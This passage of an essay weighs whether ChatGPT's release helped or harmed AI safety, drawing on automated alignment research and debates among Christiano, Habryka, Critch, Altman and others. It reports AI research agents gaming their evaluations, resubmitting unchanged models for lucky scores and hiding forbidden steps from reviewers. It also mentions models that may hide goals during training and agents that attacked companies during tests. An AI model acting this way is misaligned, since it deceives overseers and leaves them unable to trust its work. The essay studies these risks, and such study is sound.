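The Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested this on a fairly easy kind of problem. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten common faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, saw its scores on three to five benchmarks, and tried again. The agents could read each other's results but weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model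 or train on the benchmarks. The researchers rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average.

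The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people got one attempt and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better than the volunteers. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the volunteers were paid $150, so the same money buys about 37 times as many agent hours.

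In a separate test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix the same ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the audit covered only those ten faults.

For work like this, r could fall well below 0.5, which seems to favour the release. But the date when automated researchers become available depends on when AI is good enough, not directly on the wake-up. If ChatGPT brought every stage of AI progress forward by six weeks, automated safety researchers also came six weeks sooner, and the time between them and advanced AI stayed the same. The field then lost only six weeks of slower human research. The extra people whom ChatGPT attracted would also matter less once agents did most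 of the research. So automation probably reduces both the benefit and the harm of the release, but it doesn't determine which is larger.

### What automation leaves undone

The agents did well on faults that researchers already knew how to measure. Much published safety research concerns such faults, and Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics. But a model that behaves well on every benchmark could still be dangerous in a way nobody has thought to test.

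In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue that the remaining work is the hardest to hand over. Somebody eventually has to weigh all the evidence and estimate the probability that the next model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. There is no known answer to check that estimate against, and people may be consistently wrong about it. Developers can't safely find out by releasing the model and seeing whether it causes a disaster.

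Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to spot. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test to the model being tested. And because many agents run on copies of the same model, a thousand of them may repeat one error and appear to confirm each other's results.

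Some of this has already happened on a small scale. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents tried. In most cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by luck. In a few, it had tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

Automation also speeds up capabilities research, where it's usually easier to tell whether an idea worked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which describes an earlier study, noted that AI models were already helping to develop their successors and asked how alignment could keep up. Chen and colleagues think alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, because some faults will appear only when an agent works for days, and researchers may need many such runs to detect them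 reliably.

How much safety research speeds up relative to capabilities research matters more than how much it speeds up on its own. Suppose advanced AI is 24 months away at the pace of human researchers. If automation makes capabilities research three times as fast, it arrives in eight months. Safety research that runs twice as fast gets 16 months' worth of work done in that time, a third less than it would have without automation. It would have to run more than three times as fast to come out ahead.

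Capabilities research may also run into limits. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers what happens if each additional automated researcher contributes less than the last. A mild limit slows the acceleration and a strict one prevents it, although agents could still speed up research by getting smarter rather than more numerous. If capabilities research has to wait for long training runs while safety agents can test hundreds of ideas on small models, safety research could progress faster than capabilities research. But if Soares is right about the serial work, most of the delay would be in safety research.

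## Why informed observers reach different answers

Most people who have argued about ChatGPT's release agree on what happened but disagree about what would have happened otherwise, how valuable safety research was in 2022, and whether to judge OpenAI's earlier decisions together with the release. Critch, Christiano, Habryka and two commenters on Critch's post explained their views in enough detail to compare.

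### What each of them said

None of the five carried out the whole assessment, so some entries in the table have no figure.

| Observer | Baseline | Speed-up (D) | Early safety work | Stated conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | OpenAI's products are less accessible, or OpenAI doesn't exist | No figure | No figure | OpenAI has reduced existential risk on balance |
| Christiano | The public is surprised later, probably by GPT-4 | 1 to 4 weeks | Most of it is worth at most a tenth of work done close to the danger | Faster progress has probably been harmful since about GPT-3 |
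| Habryka | Nobody soon replaces OpenAI's work on RLHF | 8 to 16 weeks | No figure | The release shortened timelines and drew in less careful companies |
| Commenter who counted lost years | Nobody scales GPT-2 up into GPT-3 for years | 3 to 7 years | Worth having | OpenAI has done far more harm than good |
| Commenter who replied | OpenAI doesn't bet on language models | No figure | Mostly a dead end | OpenAI used up few useful years of research |

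Critch had a reason to care less than the others about lost research time. He expected about a 50% chance of extinction from interactions among many AI systems, some years after developers had learned to make each system obey its creators and users. Most technical safety research aims at that obedience, so more years of it wouldn't remove the danger that worried him most. When a reader asked how humanity could avoid this, he said he had no success story, but his best guess was a worldwide system of rules or norms covering the use of computing power. A longer timeline alone could not create the public support such rules need, but ChatGPT could help create it.

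The commenter who counted lost years also included a harm unrelated to research. If advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, bringing it forward by three to seven years takes three to seven years of life from everybody now alive. Anyone who gives that loss a lot of weight will object to even a short speed-up, however useful the extra safety work is.

### What their figures imply

Under the break-even rule, the release gains w(1 − r) − D months of safety work, where r is the early-work ratio. The next table applies the rule to the observers' speed-ups. Only Christiano gave anything like a value for r, so each row shows the result for three values of r. Critch gave no figures to work with.

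| Inputs | r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's speed-up, w = 3.4 months | −0.9 to −0.2 | +0.8 to +1.5 | +2.5 to +3.2 |
| Habryka's speed-up, w = 3.4 months | −3.7 to −1.8 | −2.0 to −0.1 | −0.3 to +1.6 |
| Habryka's speed-up, w = 12 months | −3.7 to −1.8 | +2.3 to +4.2 | +8.3 to +10.2 |
| The lost-years estimate, w = D = 3 to 7 years | −84 to −36 | −42 to −18 | 0 |

Habryka gets two rows because he doubted that anyone would soon have replaced ChatGPT, which suggests a delay of a year or more. With a delay that long, his speed-up estimate of eight to sixteen weeks makes the release look good at r = 0.5, which is clearly not what he believed. The likely mistake is holding the speed-up fixed. He based his estimate on a sum of money, and investors would have held that money back for longer if no rival product had appeared for a year, so the speed-up should grow with the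 delay.

Both commenters imagined a world in which OpenAI never bet on language models, so they share a row, although the one who replied gave no estimate of the speed-up. They disagree about r.

### Christiano's two answers

With Christiano's figures and an r of 0.5, the release is slightly net positive. Yet he thought faster AI progress had probably been doing net harm since about GPT-3, and he told Habryka it was reasonable to call the release "a really destructive decision by OpenAI". He objected only to treating it as $10 billion of investment that would never otherwise have happened.

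Part of the disagreement comes from treating the release as ordinary progress. Christiano uses "progress" to mean getting better models sooner, whereas the release added a chat window to a model that developers could already nearly match. In the GPT-4 baseline, the release brought the wake-up forward by 3.4 months, and one to four weeks of acceleration is only 7% to 27% of that. For progress in general, Christiano expected about half of a head start to last. Early safety work therefore has to be worth more for the release to do harm than for ordinary progress to do harm.

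The rule also leaves out the number of people entering the field. While asking Habryka about his reasoning, Christiano suggested that this might matter more than the timeline. He could believe, without contradiction, that the release shortened the timeline very little and was still a mistake because of who joined the race.

He dated the change from helpful to harmful progress to GPT-3 because he thought time had become more valuable. In his view, bringing a ChatGPT-style wake-up forward by a week in 2018 wouldn't have done much harm and might have helped, since so few people were then doing anything about the risk. He thought a week was worth much more by 2023. Conjecture, the company whose post he was answering, agreed that the change had happened but thought GPT-2 was the more likely turning point.

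Christiano had a personal stake in these estimates because he had worked on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, and critics blamed that work for ChatGPT. His wild guess was that his own part in the work between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. A low estimate favors him, but he also guessed that he was among the hundred people who had done most to speed up AI, which he would be unlikely to volunteer if he were trying to avoid blame.

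He thought it fairly likely that he would turn out to be wrong about 2023. Really good safety work might begin only once researchers had systems in which they could study the risks directly, so reaching those systems sooner would help. But he also thought recent progress could be significantly harmful if dangerous AI was very close, because the months lost would then be among the last before it arrived, and worth more.

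By late 2026 there was evidence for both answers. Researchers could study AI agents that had attacked outside companies during tests, which were far more useful for safety research than any system available in early 2023. But the attacks also gave reason to think that dangerous systems were close. If ChatGPT sped up timelines by a few weeks, the benefit to research seems to matter more, though someone who now expects catastrophe within two years could reasonably disagree.

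### Fundamentals or chance

Christiano saw a persistent difference between his view of technological progress and Habryka's. He thought progress mostly followed fundamentals, such as cheaper chips and a growing supply of skilled people, while Habryka gave more weight to chance and individual decisions. Christiano found Habryka's claims about cause and effect implausible for other technologies as well.

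Christiano and Habryka disagreed about whether John Schulman, whose team Christiano believed had built ChatGPT, would have done so without the earlier RLHF project. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Christiano thought he would obviously have built ChatGPT or something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety and would probably have stayed away from the work if someone had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling chatbots. Habryka wanted examples from teams that Christiano hadn't influenced.

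He also accused RLHF researchers of contradicting themselves. Some had told him that their work was valuable because otherwise it might never happen. If so, they couldn't excuse its side effects by saying that somebody else would have done it anyway. Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF sooner or later, and had wanted to do it early so that researchers could start on the next problem. That position is at least consistent, because it implies that developing RLHF early did a modest amount of good and a modest amount of harm.

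If fundamentals drive AI progress, ChatGPT did less both to bring forward concern about safety and to speed up AI, so this view doesn't settle whether the release was good. It favours the release only if limits such as chip prices and training times soon erase most of the time AI development gained. Observers who give chance a larger role have reason to count the release as a harm if they think one surprise hit can start a race that would otherwise never have happened.

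The evidence on ChatGPT's launch supports Christiano, since Microsoft was already in a hurry and Google, by Pichai's account, was probably only months behind. Habryka has a better case on GPT-3, which few organisations besides OpenAI could have built.

### What people do once they are alarmed

One commenter on Critch's post recalled an old argument that nobody could convince the public of the danger of AI until it was too late for a serious response. After ChatGPT, the commenter thought that argument might be wrong. Another, who had gone back and forth on Critch's claim for a month, found it reassuring that the world was now engaging with AI risk more actively and sanely.

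Conjecture's writers were less hopeful. They wrote that awareness of AI risk had arguably backfired several times before, because people who became interested in the problem ended up speeding up capabilities even more. In the rule, that would raise r. Months after the wake-up are worth more than earlier ones only if enough of the newly alarmed people go into safety work or regulation. If most of them join capabilities teams instead, the release does little for safety and shortens timelines by more.

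Critch's argument also seems to imply that if OpenAI deserves credit for letting people see an AI fail, Microsoft deserves more, because its Bing chatbot failed more spectacularly. A reader raised this with one of ChatGPT's defenders, who replied that Bing looked rushed and botched, whereas ChatGPT looked like a serious company's honest attempt that still often went wrong, which is more worrying. The reply is sensible, but the defender admitted not having checked it with any ordinary users.

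Habryka thought the regulation Critch hoped for would be much harder to achieve with Microsoft and Google both committed to AI, because these new competitors could block it. Someone replied that huge companies often welcome rules that they can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't, so the two might support a system that slowed everyone down and protected their own position.

Later statements fit the reply better than Habryka's fear. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, worries about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and wants "smart regulation" that can keep up. OpenAI has also asked for shared standards. But a chief executive can call for regulation in general and still oppose each bill, so these statements are weak evidence that competition has made regulation easier to pass.

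Safety research has grown since ChatGPT's release, but that doesn't show whether the release helped, because spending on capabilities has grown too. The answer may depend on what officials alarmed by ChatGPT do, and counts of safety research don't measure that.

### One launch or the whole company

Whether observers judge the launch or the company makes the largest difference to their answers. With r at 0.5, Christiano's speed-up implies a gain of about a month from the launch, while the lost-years estimate implies a loss of at least 18 months from OpenAI's whole strategy. Both results could be right, and someone who accepted both could approve of the launch for its effect on safety work alone and still condemn OpenAI's strategy as a whole.

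The defender who answered the question about Bing first praised ChatGPT for improving the discussion of AI risk, then explained that "ChatGPT" had also meant the steps that led to it, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. That extends the praise from one product to the whole bet on scale, which has to be weighed against years of lost time instead of weeks.

In another online discussion, about Anthropic's founders, one participant granted that GPT-3 had clearly shortened timelines with no direct benefit to safety, but still thought it was better for GPT-3 and GPT-4 to come sooner rather than later. Otherwise, the participant argued, developers would have scaled up language models later on faster chips, and progress would then have been faster. An opponent pointed out that the race after ChatGPT had itself increased Nvidia's investment in chips, but had no idea how to model the effect. The participant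 agreed that the boom had advanced chips but still thought that more time to work with early systems mattered more than longer timelines.

### What the people involved say now

Altman has become much more cautious about future systems, but he has criticized the pace of change and missteps at OpenAI, not the decision to launch ChatGPT. In July 2025, he described AI development as a race and argued that if OpenAI didn't move quickly, someone else would (Fortune, 2025). That December, he said there was a "long list of things" that hadn't been so great about ChatGPT's rapid rise, beginning with its speed (Fortune, 2025). He meant how fast society had changed, whereas critics who complain about speed are concerned with research time.

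In August 2026, Sam Altman mocked AI builders who put the chance of destroying the world at 25% but race ahead anyway for fear that the "bad guys" will get there first (Calcalist, *Sam Altman*). That is a fair description of much of the industry, and he had made a similar argument himself the year before. He also told TIME that OpenAI had made missteps, in an interview covered by ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). The company was preparing to go public at the time.

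A few days later, Altman told reporters that the next models would be "sobering for everybody", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). OpenAI was about to release one of those models, so his warning also promoted it.

The clearest change came on 30 November 2026, four years to the day after ChatGPT's release. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Turns 4* that Altman called the original ChatGPT a "bumbling preview" and expressed more reservations about the future than before. The same day, he and OpenAI president Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It proposes that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence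 Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that this was "not a natural position" for him.

Altman and Brockman based their case on present concerns. They said models have become harder to monitor as they improve, and systems far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. They also complained that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In 2025 Altman had cited competition as a reason to hurry, but now he cited it as a reason for common rules. Such rules would benefit OpenAI, which has just paused, by holding its rivals to the same limits. Altman can believe all this without thinking the 2022 launch was a mistake, because the chatbot released then was weak and easy to control.

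Hassabis has regretted how things went for some time. In 2025 he told the Guardian that, if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab longer while researchers did more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In an April 2026 interview transcribed by Versolexis, he described an ideal in which the best scientists worked together on AGI, as physicists do at CERN, and made sure they understood each step. He thought this might take an extra decade or even two.

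Hassabis's ten or twenty years come from comparing the real world with the one he would have liked, so they are not an estimate of ChatGPT's speed-up. Cancelling a single launch would not have produced that world, because his own laboratory and its rivals were already building chatbots. He also has a reason to favour this account, because ChatGPT embarrassed Google and it is more flattering to have been careful than slow. But he gave up influence over a slower path when he took charge of all Google's AI, including the consumer products, and his regret is consistent with the kind of work he had chosen before.

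Bengio changed his own plans more than either of them, and ChatGPT was part of the reason. His account is good evidence that the release could turn a leading capabilities researcher towards safety, but it concerns his own earlier judgement and doesn't weigh his change of direction against the time lost. He now runs LawZero, which depends on people taking the danger seriously. Toner's criticism in the CSET report of the haste that followed the release went against her institutional interest as an OpenAI board member. Bengio and Toner could both be right, because the same release can lead a scientist to work on safety and make a competitor hurry.

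### People who reject the question

People who doubt that advanced AI threatens humanity see its faster arrival as a benefit, because it brings new medicines and cheaper goods sooner, so for them there is no harm to offset. Yann LeCun was the best-known sceptic in the discussion of Critch's post, where one reader accused him of confidently announcing that there was nothing to worry about. His job at Meta gave him an interest in that answer, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

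Hassabis's ideal partly answers the argument from medicine. He thinks narrow systems such as AlphaFold could have delivered many of the same benefits while scientists took their time over general ones. If he is right, slower progress towards AGI could have delayed cures by less than it delayed AGI.

Timnit Gebru rejects the question for a different reason. She has criticised AI companies for the harm their products already do, and a participant in the discussion of Anthropic's founders said that she sees no existential risk. On that view, a few more researchers working on the control of superintelligence don't make up for any harm. The participant's opponent thought Gebru's standards would reduce existential risk anyway, because developers who had to give each model a defined purpose and test it like other critical software would also be less likely to build something that could cause extinction.

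That opponent did fear extinction, but doubted that safety research could prevent it. They thought that once an AGI could modify itself and build its own parts, no algorithm could control it for long, because small harmful effects would accumulate faster than anyone could correct them. If so, a month of safety research is worth nothing either before or after the wake-up, and r has no meaning. Delay would still be worth something, but awareness would help only if it led people to agree not to build such systems.

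The other participant thought this asked too much. Nobody has a theoretical guarantee that a language model will learn grammar, yet models learn it reliably, and safety might work the same way. The participant also argued that people who care a lot about lost time usually believe both that practical safety work at the leading companies is very unlikely to succeed and that theoretical work unrelated to modern AI has a good chance. The opponent disagreed, saying that people with very different outlooks were just as pessimistic about the companies.

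The participant's point explains much of the disagreement over r. Every month of acceleration sets back a theorist who needs decades, but an engineer who needs a strong model to experiment on may not be hurt by getting it early. Someone who expects both to fail has no reason to count researchers.

Christiano conceded part of this in his defence of RLHF. He wrote that if training AI on human judgements can't lead to a safe system, that would be a powerful argument against his work, because most of its benefits wouldn't be real. But he didn't think anyone had shown that it can't. One of the main worries is that a model will learn to behave well in training while hiding other goals. He thought the existing arguments made this plausible but couldn't justify being 90% confident, rather than 50%, that it would happen despite simple precautions. He called it an open question for experiment, and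 researchers need capable models to run those experiments.
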